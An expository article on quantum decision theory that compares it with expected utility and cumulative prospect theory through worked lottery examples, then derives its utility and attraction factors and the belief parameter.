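# Quantum decision theory for lotteries with gains and losses, and for games

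## Expected utility, prospect theory and choices that vary

Quantum decision theory is a mathematical theory of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette of ETH Zürich introduced it in 2008, and they use it to predict what fraction of a group will pick each option. Its mathematics comes from the physics of quantum measurement, but people can use the theory without believing that brains are quantum devices. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include both founders, calls the mathematics just a convenient tool.

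Expected utility supplies one of the two terms in the quantum formula, and prospect theory is the main rival to quantum decision theory.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of possible payoffs and their probabilities, which add up to one. Payoffs can be gains or losses, and a lottery that contains both is a mixed lottery. A sure payment is a lottery with a single payoff at probability one.

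One pair of lotteries from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 article *Prospect Theory* shows most of the difficulty. Offered either 4,000 with probability 0.8 (and otherwise nothing) or 3,000 for certain, 80 per cent of people took the certain 3,000. But 92 per cent took the gamble when the choice was between losing 4,000 with probability 0.8 and losing 3,000 for certain. Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal of preference the reflection effect.

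The 1979 study used hypothetical payoffs and small samples, so replication matters. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports a repeat of the study with 4,098 participants in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the items, though the effects were somewhat weaker than in the original.

The simplest rule is to choose the lottery with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. The risky gain has an expected value of 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200, more than the sure gain of 3,000. The risky loss has an expected value of −3,200, worse than the sure loss of 3,000. Someone following this rule would therefore take the risky gain and the sure loss, but the majority did the opposite both times.

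Subtracting a penalty for risk from the expected value does not explain both preferences. The two gambles have the same standard deviation, 1,600, so they receive the same penalty. That penalty must exceed 200 to explain the preference for the sure gain. The gamble over losses would then be worth less than −3,400, yet 92 per cent of people preferred it to a sure loss of 3,000.

Expected utility theory goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it axioms in the 1940s. It puts a utility u(x) in place of each sum of money x. The expected utility of a lottery L with payoffs x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

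U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

A person who follows the theory calculates U for every lottery on offer and chooses the one with the largest value. Only the ranking of the lotteries matters, so adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change any choice.

The theory represents attitudes to risk through the curvature of the utility function. If each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before (a concave function), a sure amount is preferred to any gamble with the same expected value. For example, if the utility of a gain is its square root, the sure 3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6, which gives the majority's choice. More generally, with u(x) = x^a, the sure gain has the higher expected utility whenever a is below about 0.776.

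That repair does not work for losses. If u is a concave function of a person's total wealth, as economists usually assume, the person is averse to risk. The risky loss also has the worse expected value, so such a person would take the sure loss at every level of wealth, but only 8 per cent of respondents took it.

One can bend the utility curve the other way for losses, with u(x) = −(−x)^a when x is negative. Any exponent a below 0.776 then fits both choices. But the bend has to change direction at the person's current wealth, so someone who has just become 3,000 richer must count gains and losses from the new level. A fixed utility function of total wealth cannot do this, so the repair gives up a good part of the standard theory.

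No utility function can explain some other choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 156 money managers bets on the change in the Dow Jones index between one day's close and the next. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Sixty-eight per cent chose the sure $25,000. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options had paid for a change below 30, and 77 per cent chose the option that could pay $75,000.

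If u(0) = 0, taking the sure 25,000 implies that u(25,000) times the probability of a change of 30 points or more exceeds u(75,000) times the probability of a change above 35. Taking the 75,000 in the second problem implies the reverse, yet 53 per cent of the managers made both choices. Expected utility multiplies each utility by the probability itself, so a payment common to both options drops out of the comparison. The common payment still affected these managers' choices, because it made one of the options certain.

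### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman change expected utility in two places. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually the present state of affairs, and not their final wealth. And they multiply each value by a decision weight that differs from the probability. Cumulative prospect theory is the 1992 version, which improves on the theory of 1979. (Its authors call a lottery a "prospect", a word that has another meaning in quantum decision theory.)

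The value function has one branch for gains and another for losses:

v(x) = x^α for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for x < 0

When the exponents are below one, the curve flattens farther from zero on both sides, so the step from 100 to 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. λ measures loss aversion. When λ is above one, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and the curve has a kink at the reference point.

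The weighting functions turn a probability p into a weight, with one curve for gains and one for losses:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

When γ and δ are below one but not too small, both curves are shaped like an inverted S. They give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones, and they are steepest near impossibility and certainty. The steepness near certainty accounts for the money managers' extra liking for a sure thing.

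A lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the value V = w(p)v(x). With more payoffs, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, so it is called cumulative prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a die roll in which you receive the number shown, in dollars, if it is even and pay it if it is odd. The best result, a gain of 6, has the weight w⁺(1/6). The weight of the 4 is w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), the weighted chance of winning at least 4 minus the weighted chance of winning more than 4. Likewise, the weight of the 2 is w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). The weights of the losses are calculated in the same way with w⁻, starting from the worst loss.

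With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of γ, 0.61, the three gains get weights of 0.239, 0.097 and 0.085, although each has a probability of 0.167. Only the extreme payoff gets a weight above its probability. The 1979 version weighted every probability separately, so a lottery with many small probabilities could get too much total weight. The formula sometimes ranked a lottery above another that was at least as good in every respect. Using cumulative probabilities removes that defect.

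The parameter values come from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each came to three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a lottery and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. The student then made the same choices with a more closely spaced set of amounts, which narrowed down the sum that was worth as much to them as the lottery. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately. The median exponents α and β were both 0.88, the median λ was 2.25, and the weighting parameters were γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69.

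For the 1979 pair, these medians give the following values.

| Option | v(payoff) | Weight | V | Share choosing it in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 4,000 with probability 0.8 | 1,478 | 0.607 | 898 | 20% |
| Gain 3,000 for certain | 1,148 | 1 | 1,148 | 80% |
| Lose 4,000 with probability 0.8 | −3,327 | 0.669 | −2,225 | 92% |
| Lose 3,000 for certain | −2,583 | 1 | −2,583 | 8% |

In each half of the table, most people chose the option with the higher V. The students in the 1992 study never saw stakes as high as 4,000, so the table applies the estimates some way beyond the data behind them. The choice of currency doesn't affect the rankings, because with equal exponents for gains and losses, changing the unit multiplies every V by the same number.

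For this pair of choices, the theory's correct predictions depend on the probability weights, as switching off one part of the theory at a time shows. With the exponent of 0.88 but plain probabilities, the risky gain is worth 0.8 × 1,478 = 1,183, more than the sure 1,148, so the predicted choice is wrong. The prediction for losses is wrong too. With the weights but value proportional to money, the risky gain is worth 0.607 × 4,000 = 2,430 against 3,000, and the risky loss comes to 2,676 against 3,000 (both times λ), so both predictions are right. The curvature of the value function favours the same choices, but an exponent of 0.88 is too close to one to settle either by itself (it would have to be below about 0.776). Loss aversion has no effect because λ multiplies both losses equally.

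Probability weighting also explains why people are not always risk averse over gains and risk seeking over losses. In the 1992 experiment, when the probability was one half or more, 88 per cent of choices about gains were risk averse and 87 per cent of choices about losses were risk seeking. When the probability was 0.1 or less, 78 per cent of choices about gains were risk seeking and 80 per cent of choices about losses were risk averse. The median student valued a one-in-ten chance of 50 dollars at 9 dollars, nearly twice its expected value. Tversky and Kahneman call these four tendencies the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four.

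Loss aversion can be seen only in mixed lotteries, which can end in either a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how large a gain they would need to accept a lottery with equal chances of winning that amount and losing 100 dollars. The median answer was 202 dollars. For losses of 25 and 150 dollars, the medians were 61 and 280 dollars, so people wanted roughly twice what they stood to lose.

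A further comparison shows that the kink is at zero. The students considered an even chance of losing 20 dollars or winning 50. When the possible loss rose from 20 to 50 dollars, they wanted the possible gain to rise by 62 dollars to make up for it. Tversky and Kahneman then added 70 dollars to every payoff, which turned all the losses into gains. The students now wanted only 29 dollars more in the higher payoff to make up for the same 30-dollar drop in the lower one. This difference is very hard to explain with a theory that has no reference point.

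However, the median parameters do not reproduce these answers closely. With these parameters, the gain that brings V to zero for an even chance of losing 100 dollars is about 274 dollars, well above the 202 that people asked for. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic and put more weight on the qualitative pattern than on the parameter values.

### From one choice to a probability

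Both theories as they stand are deterministic. Each assigns a number to every lottery, and the person always chooses the lottery with the higher number. Real people are less consistent. When Tversky and Kahneman had the same students value six of their lotteries again in another session, the correlation between the first and second valuations averaged only 0.55. Kovalenko and colleagues report that in experiments with repeated choices, people commonly switch in 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

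This makes a figure like "80 per cent took the sure gain" ambiguous. Perhaps four people in five always take it and the fifth never does, or perhaps everyone takes it with probability 0.8. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. Nobody would switch in the first case, while 32 per cent would switch in the second if each person's two choices were independent (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Real groups presumably lie somewhere in between.

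To get probabilities out of a deterministic theory, one has to add a rule for the randomness. The most common is logistic. If options A and B have the values V(A) and V(B), the probability of choosing A is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ[V(B) − V(A)]))

When the two options have equal values, the probability of choosing A is one half. As A's value rises above the other's, this probability approaches one, at a rate set by the steepness φ. At φ = 0 the probability is one half whatever the values, and as φ grows without limit the model reduces to the deterministic theory.

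In the gains problem of the worked pair, the sure option's value is about 250 units higher than the gamble's, and φ must be about 0.0055 to reproduce the 80 per cent of people who chose it. In the losses problem, the gamble's value is about 357 units higher, and the rule with the same φ predicts that 88 per cent will gamble. The observed share was 92 per cent, so the prediction is reasonably close given that no parameter was adjusted to fit the losses problem.

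Loss aversion increases the predicted majority here, even though it cannot change which loss people prefer. It widens the gap between the two values, and the logistic rule turns a wider gap into a larger majority. With λ = 1, the prediction for losses falls to 71 per cent.

Cumulative prospect theory with this rule is called logit-CPT, and Kovalenko and colleagues use it as the benchmark for quantum decision theory. Unlike the 1992 formulas, their version has a single exponent α for both gains and losses, and a single weighting function due to the economist Drazen Prelec, w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ). Here γ sets the curvature and δ the general height, so γ and δ have different meanings than in the 1992 formulas. With λ and φ, the model has five parameters.

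The logistic rule is one of many ways to model choices that vary. It keeps the values fixed and makes the response random, an approach that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. In the tradition of Louis Thurstone, the values fluctuate from one occasion to the next, and the person always takes the option with the higher value at the moment. Other models let people move between several complete sets of preferences. The simplest model has a fixed slip rate, so the person knows which option is better but picks the wrong one a certain share of the time.

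The same theory of value can give very different predictions depending on the choice of rule. Suppose a slip rate of 20 per cent explains why 80 per cent took the sure gain. Then 80 per cent should also take the risky loss, and multiplying all the payoffs by ten should change nothing. Under the logistic rule with φ held at 0.0055, multiplying the payoffs by ten widens the gap in value about 7.6 times, so practically everyone should take the sure gain. Kovalenko and colleagues cite studies in which different random components led to opposite predictions from one core theory. They conclude that the random part should be central to a theory rather than an afterthought.

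Researchers interpret the randomness in different ways. Many economists treat it as error, where the person has a best option but sometimes misjudges it or fails to carry out the choice. Others attribute it to the observer, who cannot see everything that affects the person's preferences. Kovalenko and colleagues hold that the choice itself is random, and they argue that some variability may be useful because a person who occasionally tries the less attractive option learns about a changing environment. The logistic formula is compatible with all three interpretations, so a good fit does not favour any of them.

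Yukalov and Sornette (2018), in *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory*, also treat choice as inherently probabilistic, not as probabilistic because of error. In their theory, as Favre, Wittwer and colleagues (2016) summarize it in *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices*, the probability of choosing an option is the sum of an objective utility factor and a subjective attraction factor. Yukalov and Sornette call any choice problem of this kind a "game", even though it has only one player.

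## How a choice probability splits into utility and interference

Quantum decision theory takes its two-part probability from the rule physicists use for events that can happen along several unobserved routes. The standard example is the double-slit experiment, whose analysis uses nearly all the mathematics the theory borrows.

### Amplitudes and the double slit

A source fires particles at a screen with two slits, and detectors behind the screen register where each particle arrives. In ordinary probability theory, the probability that a particle reaches a given detector is the probability that it gets there through the left slit plus the probability that it gets there through the right slit. When nobody observes the slits, some detectors register more particles than this sum predicts, and others register almost none.

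Quantum theory assigns an amplitude to each route. An amplitude is a complex number, and you can picture it as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with a length and a direction. To find the probability, you put the arrows end to end and square the distance from start to finish. For two routes with amplitudes z₁ and z₂, this gives

|z₁ + z₂|² = |z₁|² + |z₂|² + 2|z₁||z₂| cos Δ

where |z| is the length of an arrow and Δ is the angle between the two arrows, known as the phase difference. Ordinary probability theory has only the two squares. The term with the cosine is the interference term, and it can be positive or negative.

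Suppose that either slit alone would bring 1 per cent of the particles to a detector, so each arrow is 0.1 long. If the arrows point the same way, their sum is 0.2 long and the detector registers 4 per cent. If they point in opposite directions, it registers nothing. It registers 2 per cent, the sum of the two separate probabilities, only when the arrows are at right angles.

The interference disappears if the experimenter finds out which slit each particle goes through. Yukalov and Sornette (2016), in *Inconclusive quantum measurements and decisions under uncertainty*, build their theory on this fact. They call a particle's arrival at a detector an operationally testable event, because anyone can see whether it happened. They call its passage through an unobserved slit an inconclusive event, and they attribute the interference to this event occurring at an intermediate stage of the experiment.

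Most systems have more than two possibilities, so physicists collect the amplitudes in a list called a state vector. The vectors belong to a Hilbert space, which is a space with a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. For vectors π = (b₁, b₂, …) and ψ = (c₁, c₂, …), this number is

⟨π|ψ⟩ = b₁\*c₁ + b₂\*c₂ + …

where the asterisk reverses the angle of an arrow and leaves its length alone. If a system is in the state ψ, the probability of finding it in the state π is |⟨π|ψ⟩|². The double-slit formula is the case with two products in the sum, one for each slit.

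### From slits to hesitations

An experimenter sees which lottery a person picks but not the doubts and deliberations before the choice. In quantum decision theory, this unobserved stage corresponds to the slits in a double-slit experiment, and the final choice to the detector.

Favre and colleagues give an example of such a hesitation. The chooser may be confident that she has understood the task and that the experimenter will play out the lottery as announced, or she may not believe this. These are two modes of one inconclusive event. She picks a lottery but may never settle whether she trusts the set-up.

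| Double-slit experiment | Choice between lotteries | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival at detector n | Choice of lottery n | Aₙ |
| Passage through an unobserved slit | Unresolved hesitation, with modes B₁, B₂, … | B |
| Arrival at detector n by an unknown route | Prospect: choice of lottery n with the hesitation unresolved | πₙ |
| State of the particle | Strategic state of the decision maker | ψ |

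The strategic state represents the beliefs, habits and principles of one particular person. Yukalov and Sornette (2008), in *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory*, compare it to a fingerprint. It has no close parallel in a physics laboratory, where the experimenter measures a passive object. The state can change over time, and Favre and colleagues use this to explain why the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. They mention influences as ordinary as breathing and digestion.

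The 2008 article illustrates the idea with a choice that does not involve lotteries. Someone is deciding between two friends, A and B, and also wants to become rich but has not decided whether to do so through hard work or crime. The probability of choosing A is the probability of A with hard work, plus the probability of A with crime, plus an interference term that arises because the person has not decided how to become rich.

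Yukalov and Sornette (2011), in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, formally state that their theory, unlike some others, does not treat the brain or consciousness as a quantum system. They add that they could do without the word "quantum" altogether, and note that the physicist Max Tegmark has criticised proposed quantum mechanisms in the brain as unrealistic. Yukalov and Sornette (2009), in *Quantum decision theory as quantum theory of measurement*, compare their borrowing of quantum mathematics to the history of calculus, which began with the motion of planets and is now used in fields unrelated to gravity.

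They borrow from quantum mechanics because emotions and subconscious processes are hard to measure. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities without describing any hidden variables beneath them, and they hope for the same advantage in psychology. The disclaimer is not quite uniform, however. Kovalenko and colleagues write that the theory is meant to encompass superposition processes "down to the neuronal level", although none of the formulas depends on this.

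### Separating the two terms

For two lotteries and two modes of hesitation, the strategic state has four amplitudes, one for each combination:

ψ = (c₁₁, c₁₂, c₂₁, c₂₂), with |c₁₁|² + |c₁₂|² + |c₂₁|² + |c₂₂|² = 1

The first index is the lottery and the second is the mode. A prospect has entries only for its own lottery:

π₁ = (b₁, b₂, 0, 0)

π₂ = (0, 0, b₁, b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the amplitudes of the two modes in the hesitation. In their 2016 and 2018 articles, Yukalov and Sornette use the same pair for every lottery, while Favre and colleagues give each lottery its own. The algebra for a single lottery is the same either way.

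The probability of choosing lottery 1 is the squared length of ⟨π₁|ψ⟩ = b₁\*c₁₁ + b₂\*c₁₂. We write z₁ and z₂ for these two products. Expanding the square gives four terms, which fit into a small table.

| | z₁\* | z₂\* |
|---|---|---|
| **z₁** | \|z₁\|² | z₁z₂\* |
| **z₂** | z₂z₁\* | \|z₂\|² |

On the diagonal, each mode meets itself. Off the diagonal, each mode meets the other one. The utility factor f is the sum of the diagonal terms, and the attraction factor q is the sum of the off-diagonal terms:

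f(π₁) = |z₁|² + |z₂|²

q(π₁) = z₁z₂\* + z₂z₁\* = 2|z₁||z₂| cos Δ

p(π₁) = f(π₁) + q(π₁)

The utility factor is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, but the attraction factor q can be positive or negative, depending on the angle. With more modes, the table has more rows and columns, and q is the sum of the entries for all pairs of different modes. With a single mode there are no such pairs, so q is zero.

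Yukalov and Sornette argue in both the 2008 survey and the 2011 article that interference also cannot arise without uncertainty. They take uncertainty to be absent when the prospect state coincides with the strategic state, so that the person chooses that prospect with probability one. But their formula does not give q = 0 in this case. If the state has two equally weighted modes, each product is one half, so the diagonal terms add up to 0.5 and the off-diagonal terms, which are the interference, supply the other 0.5.

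The names of the two terms are an interpretation, since the algebra does not connect the diagonal term with money or the off-diagonal term with feelings. Yukalov and Sornette point out that the diagonal term has the form of an expected utility, because it is a sum of probabilities |c|², each multiplied by a weight |b|². The resemblance is only formal, because these are the probabilities of the chooser's modes of hesitation, whereas expected utility uses the probabilities of the lottery's payoffs.

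The stronger reason for the name is Niels Bohr's correspondence principle from physics, the principle that a quantum theory should turn into the classical theory when the quantum effects vanish. If q is zero, p equals f, so Yukalov and Sornette take f from classical decision theory and calculate it from the expected utilities of the lotteries by a separate rule. The choice remains random even at q = 0, with f as its probability, so the limit is a probabilistic version of expected utility theory.

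### A worked example

Let all four amplitudes in the strategic state have a length of 0.5, so their squares add up to one. Let |b₁|² be 1.2 and |b₂|² be 0.8. The squared lengths of the two products are then 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, for both lotteries. The utility factor is 0.5 in each case, and the attraction factor is

q = 2 × √(0.3 × 0.2) × cos Δ = 0.49 cos Δ

Suppose the angle between the two products is 120 degrees for lottery 1 and 60 degrees for lottery 2. The cosines are −0.5 and 0.5.

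| | f | cos Δ | q | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.245 | 0.255 |
| Lottery 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.745 |

The lotteries have the same utility factor, yet about three people in four choose lottery 2. Expected utility theory ranks them equally. In quantum decision theory, the preference for lottery 2 comes entirely from the angles.

### What the authors derive and what they impose

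The split into f and q is an identity, which holds for any amplitudes. It is also a matter of algebra that p cannot be negative, because it is a square. The theory needs three further conditions:

p(π₁) + p(π₂) + … = 1

f(π₁) + f(π₂) + … = 1

q(π₁) + q(π₂) + … = 0

Yukalov and Sornette call the condition on q the alternation law. It means that attraction moves probability between options without changing the total.

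Yukalov and Sornette (2008) state in *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory* that the condition on p is imposed. Favre and colleagues explain that the condition is necessary because a vector in this space can also move to states that match neither lottery. The experiment offers only two answers, and the experimenters discard the data of anyone who gives neither. Favre and colleagues therefore divide each squared amplitude by the sum of the squared amplitudes for the available prospects.

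The condition on f is also an assumption, and the article on mathematical structure again presents it as one. In later articles, Yukalov and Sornette support it with the correspondence principle. They argue that f must behave like a classical probability because it is the probability that remains when q vanishes. This argument does not show that the diagonal terms must add up to one when interference is present, because it covers only the case without interference.

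If the p terms sum to one and the f terms sum to one, then by subtraction the q terms sum to zero. This is the alternation law, which Yukalov and Sornette state as a theorem, but it is a theorem only under these two normalisations.

The condition on f restricts which angles are possible, as changing one angle in the worked example shows. If the angle for lottery 2 is also 120 degrees, each lottery has a squared amplitude of 0.255, and the total is 0.51. Dividing by 0.51, as Favre and colleagues do, makes each choice probability 0.5. But it also makes each utility factor 0.98, so the utility factors add up to 1.96 and the attraction factors to −0.96. To satisfy all three conditions, the angle for lottery 2 has to offset the angle for lottery 1.

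Suppose that in the strategic state a person's attitude to the lotteries and her hesitation are independent, so that each of the four amplitudes is a product of one number for the lottery and one for the mode. If the lotteries also share b₁ and b₂, the angle is the same for both. Their attraction factors then have the same sign and can add up to zero only if both are zero, so a doubt that bears equally on all options cannot make one of them more attractive than another.

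Physicists call a state vector entangled when it does not factor into such products. Yukalov and Sornette also connect interference with entanglement, which they illustrate with a choice of spouse. If A would never marry a gangster and B would find a hard worker dull, the only combinations left are A with hard work and B with crime. The choice of spouse and the choice between hard work and crime then depend on each other.

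### Free lengths and free phases

In physics, state vectors normally have a length of one. The strategic state does too, but the prospect states do not. In the worked example, the squared length of π₁ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Yukalov and Sornette deliberately do not fix these lengths, because normalising the prospect states as well as the probabilities could make the conditions inconsistent.

The two utility factors must add up to one. Without rescaling, their sum is a weighted average of |b₁|² and |b₂|², with weights from the strategic state that add up to one. If the prospect states had length one, |b₁|² and |b₂|² would also add up to one, so their weighted average could equal one only if a single mode had all the weight. With a single mode there is no interference, so every attraction factor would be zero. Dividing by the total, as Favre and colleagues do, avoids this because it has the same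 effect as making the prospect states longer.

The free lengths also make a prospect different from an ordinary measurement. A prospect's operator, |π⟩⟨π|, turns a strategic state into a choice probability. In a simple quantum measurement, applying the operator twice has the same effect as applying it once, so repeating the measurement immediately gives the same result. In the example, applying the operator of π₁ twice has twice the effect of applying it once. Yukalov and Sornette defend this property by remarking that marrying twice is not the same as marrying once.

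In physics, the operators for a complete set of outcomes add up to the identity, the operator that leaves every vector unchanged, so the probabilities automatically add up to one. The prospect operators generally do not add up to the identity in an individual choice. Yukalov and Sornette treat b₁ and b₂ as random numbers and suggest that the prospect operators may add up to the identity only on average.

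This solution can remove the systematic effect of attraction that the theory should explain. The identity has no off-diagonal entries, so the product b₁\*b₂ must average to zero. If b₁ and b₂ vary independently of the strategic state, the attraction factor of every lottery also averages to zero, and a large group would show no systematic effect. One can avoid this either by imposing the normalisation separately on each choice, as in the worked example, or by letting the hesitation amplitudes vary with the strategic state.

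The phases are free as well, since nothing in the description of two lotteries implies an angle of 120 degrees. If both angles in the example were 90 degrees, half of people would choose each lottery. If the angle were 0 degrees for lottery 1 and 180 degrees for lottery 2, 99 per cent would choose lottery 1, and exchanging the two angles would reduce that to 1 per cent. The lengths are free too, so a suitable choice of vectors can also produce any utility factor between zero and one.

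The formalism alone therefore makes no numerical predictions, which require one further rule to fix f and others to give the sign and size of q. Yukalov and Sornette write in their 2016 article that readers can apply the final formulas as prescriptions without studying their justification.

### How large the attraction factor can be

Because a choice probability lies between zero and one, q must lie between −f and 1 − f. If an option has a utility factor of 0.2, its attraction factor could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, so its choice probability could still take any value from zero to one.

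Kovalenko and colleagues derive a tighter limit for two options with two modes each. Let x be the share of the first mode in the utility factor of option A, so that the squared lengths of the two products are xf and (1 − x)f. The attraction factor is then

q = 2f √(x(1 − x)) cos Δ

The square root is largest when x is one half, and its value there is also one half. The cosine lies between −1 and 1. So q can never be larger in size than f. The same reasoning for option B shows that its attraction factor cannot be larger in size than its own utility factor, which is 1 − f. By the alternation law the two attraction factors have the same size, and both limits apply to it:

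|q| ≤ min(f, 1 − f)

In the worked example x is 0.6, and the largest possible attraction factor is 0.49, just under the limit of 0.5.

The following table gives the limit for several utility factors, together with the choice probabilities that it allows.

| Utility factor f | Largest size of q | Possible choice probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 1 |
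| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1 |

With two modes, attraction can at most double the probability given by utility alone. It can make most people reject the option with the higher utility factor only if that factor is below 0.75. An experiment could violate these limits. For example, if an option had a utility factor of 0.8 and fewer than 60 per cent of people chose it, no pair of phases could reproduce the result. The theory's typical attraction factor of 0.25 also falls within these limits only when the utility factor f is between 0.25 and 0.75.

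Kovalenko and colleagues derive the limit for a single state vector, but experiments usually report the choices of a group whose members differ. Physicists describe such a mixture with a density matrix, usually written ρ. It contains averages of the products of amplitudes over all the state vectors in the mixture. Yukalov and Sornette use it in the 2018 version of the theory even for one person, because a decision maker is a member of society and not an isolated object. The general formulas are

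f(πₙ) = Σ |b_α|² ⟨nα|ρ|nα⟩, summed over all modes α

q(πₙ) = Σ b_α\*b_β ⟨nα|ρ|nβ⟩, summed over all pairs of different modes α and β

Here ⟨nα|ρ|nβ⟩ is the density matrix entry for lottery n in the row of mode α and the column of mode β. As before, f uses the diagonal entries and q uses the off-diagonal ones.

Suppose three quarters of a group have the angles of the worked example and the other quarter have them the other way round. The average cosine for lottery 1 is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.25. The attraction factor shrinks to −0.122, and 38 per cent of the group choose lottery 1. If the angles were spread evenly over the whole circle, the cosines would cancel and only f would remain. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence. Yukalov and Sornette suggest that in decisions it can result from accumulating information.

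The limit on q also holds for a density matrix. The formula with x shows that the size of q is at most f for each state vector in the mixture. The size of an average cannot exceed the average of the sizes, so the group's attraction factor for option A is no larger in size than its utility factor for A, and the same is true of option B. Since the group's two utility factors add up to one and its two attraction factors add up to zero, the limit min(f, 1 − f) follows as before. Differences between people can only bring the attraction factor further below the limit.

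The number of modes matters much more. Kovalenko and colleagues assume two unspecified modes for each option, while the general theory allows any number. With M modes, the choice probability can be as high as M times f, up to a maximum of one. For an option with a utility factor of 0.2, a third mode raises the highest possible choice probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Five modes raise it to one, because five arrows with a squared length of 0.04 each give f = 0.2, and if they all point the same way, their total length is 5 × 0.2 = 1. A result that violates the two-mode limit would therefore rule out two modes of hesitation, but a model with more modes could still fit it.

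## The utility factor for gains, losses and mixed cases

Numerical estimates in quantum decision theory need assumptions unrelated to quantum theory, according to *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of the approach. For the utility factor, Yukalov and Sornette took these assumptions from information theory and mathematical psychology. In their 2018 article, they turned the expected utilities of the lotteries into probabilities that add up to one and gave a formula for every combination of signs the utilities can have.

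### Deriving the rule

Suppose you want to estimate what share of people would choose each lottery if only utility mattered. You start with a first guess g₁, g₂, … (the prior) and change it as little as possible to make it agree with something you know. The Kullback-Leibler information measures the size of the change:

f₁ ln(f₁/g₁) + f₂ ln(f₂/g₂) + …

It is zero when every f equals its g, and positive otherwise.

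The new values have to satisfy two conditions. They must add up to one, and they must give a particular average utility U:

f₁U₁ + f₂U₂ + … = U

Here U₁ is the expected utility of lottery 1, and the average weights each lottery by the share of people who choose it.

The standard way to minimise a quantity under such conditions is to attach an unknown constant, a Lagrange multiplier, to each of them. Let γ belong to the condition that the shares add up to one, and β to the condition on average utility. Setting the derivative with respect to fₙ to zero then gives

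ln(fₙ/gₙ) + 1 + γ − βUₙ = 0

so fₙ is proportional to gₙ exp(βUₙ). If the prior is the same for every lottery, this is the logistic rule again, with expected utility in place of the value from prospect theory.

Yukalov and Sornette require a lottery's utility factor to approach one as its expected utility grows without limit, to approach zero as the expected utility falls without limit, and never to decrease when the expected utility rises. They object to a uniform prior because it does not satisfy the two limits. This is true at β = 0, where a uniform prior gives every lottery the same share regardless of its expected utility. But for any positive β, the logistic rule satisfies all three requirements.

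They take their prior from Luce's choice axiom. In the form they use, each option has a scale value λ, and the probability of choosing the option is its share of the total, λₙ/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). For lotteries they set

λ = U if U ≥ 0

λ = 1/|U| if U < 0

The utility factor is therefore

fₙ = λₙ exp(βUₙ) / [λ₁ exp(βU₁) + λ₂ exp(βU₂) + …]

Luce's axiom does not determine these scale values. One could equally well set λ = exp(U), which leads back to a logistic rule. Yukalov and Sornette justify 1/|U| by saying that larger losses should rank lower, but many other decreasing functions of |U| would also rank them lower.

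They also appeal to the Shore-Johnson theorem, which says that the distribution minimising the Kullback-Leibler information is the only one that meets certain consistency conditions. The theorem takes the prior and the constraints as given, and the result depends heavily on both. In their 2016 article, Yukalov and Sornette used no separate prior and constrained the average logarithm of utility instead of the average utility. The same kind of minimisation then gave power laws, with f proportional to U^α for gains and to |U|^(−γ) for losses, where γ is now a positive exponent. For lotteries worth 3.2 and 3, the power law gives the better one a utility factor of 0.516 at α = 1 and 0.656 at α = 10.

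### The belief parameter

Yukalov and Sornette call β the belief parameter. In the 2018 article, it expresses how strongly the decision maker believes that the problem is correctly posed. Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, describe it as belief in the fairness of the decision procedure. For two lotteries, its effect is easiest to see in the ratio of the utility factors:

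f₁/f₂ = (λ₁/λ₂) exp(β[U₁ − U₂])

If lottery 1 has the higher expected utility, the exponential grows without limit as β rises and eventually outweighs any fixed ratio of positive scale values. Then f₁ approaches one and f₂ approaches zero, which restores the deterministic rule of expected utility theory. The table shows this convergence for lotteries worth 3.2 and 3.

| β | f for the lottery worth 3.2 | f for the lottery worth 3 |
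|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 0.983 | 0.017 |

In the derivation, the average utility U determines β. For this pair the average is 3.103 at β = 0. If it were 3.15, three quarters of people would have to choose the better lottery, and β would be about 5.2. But the average depends on the choices the theory should predict, so in practice a researcher has to fit β to data or assume a value.

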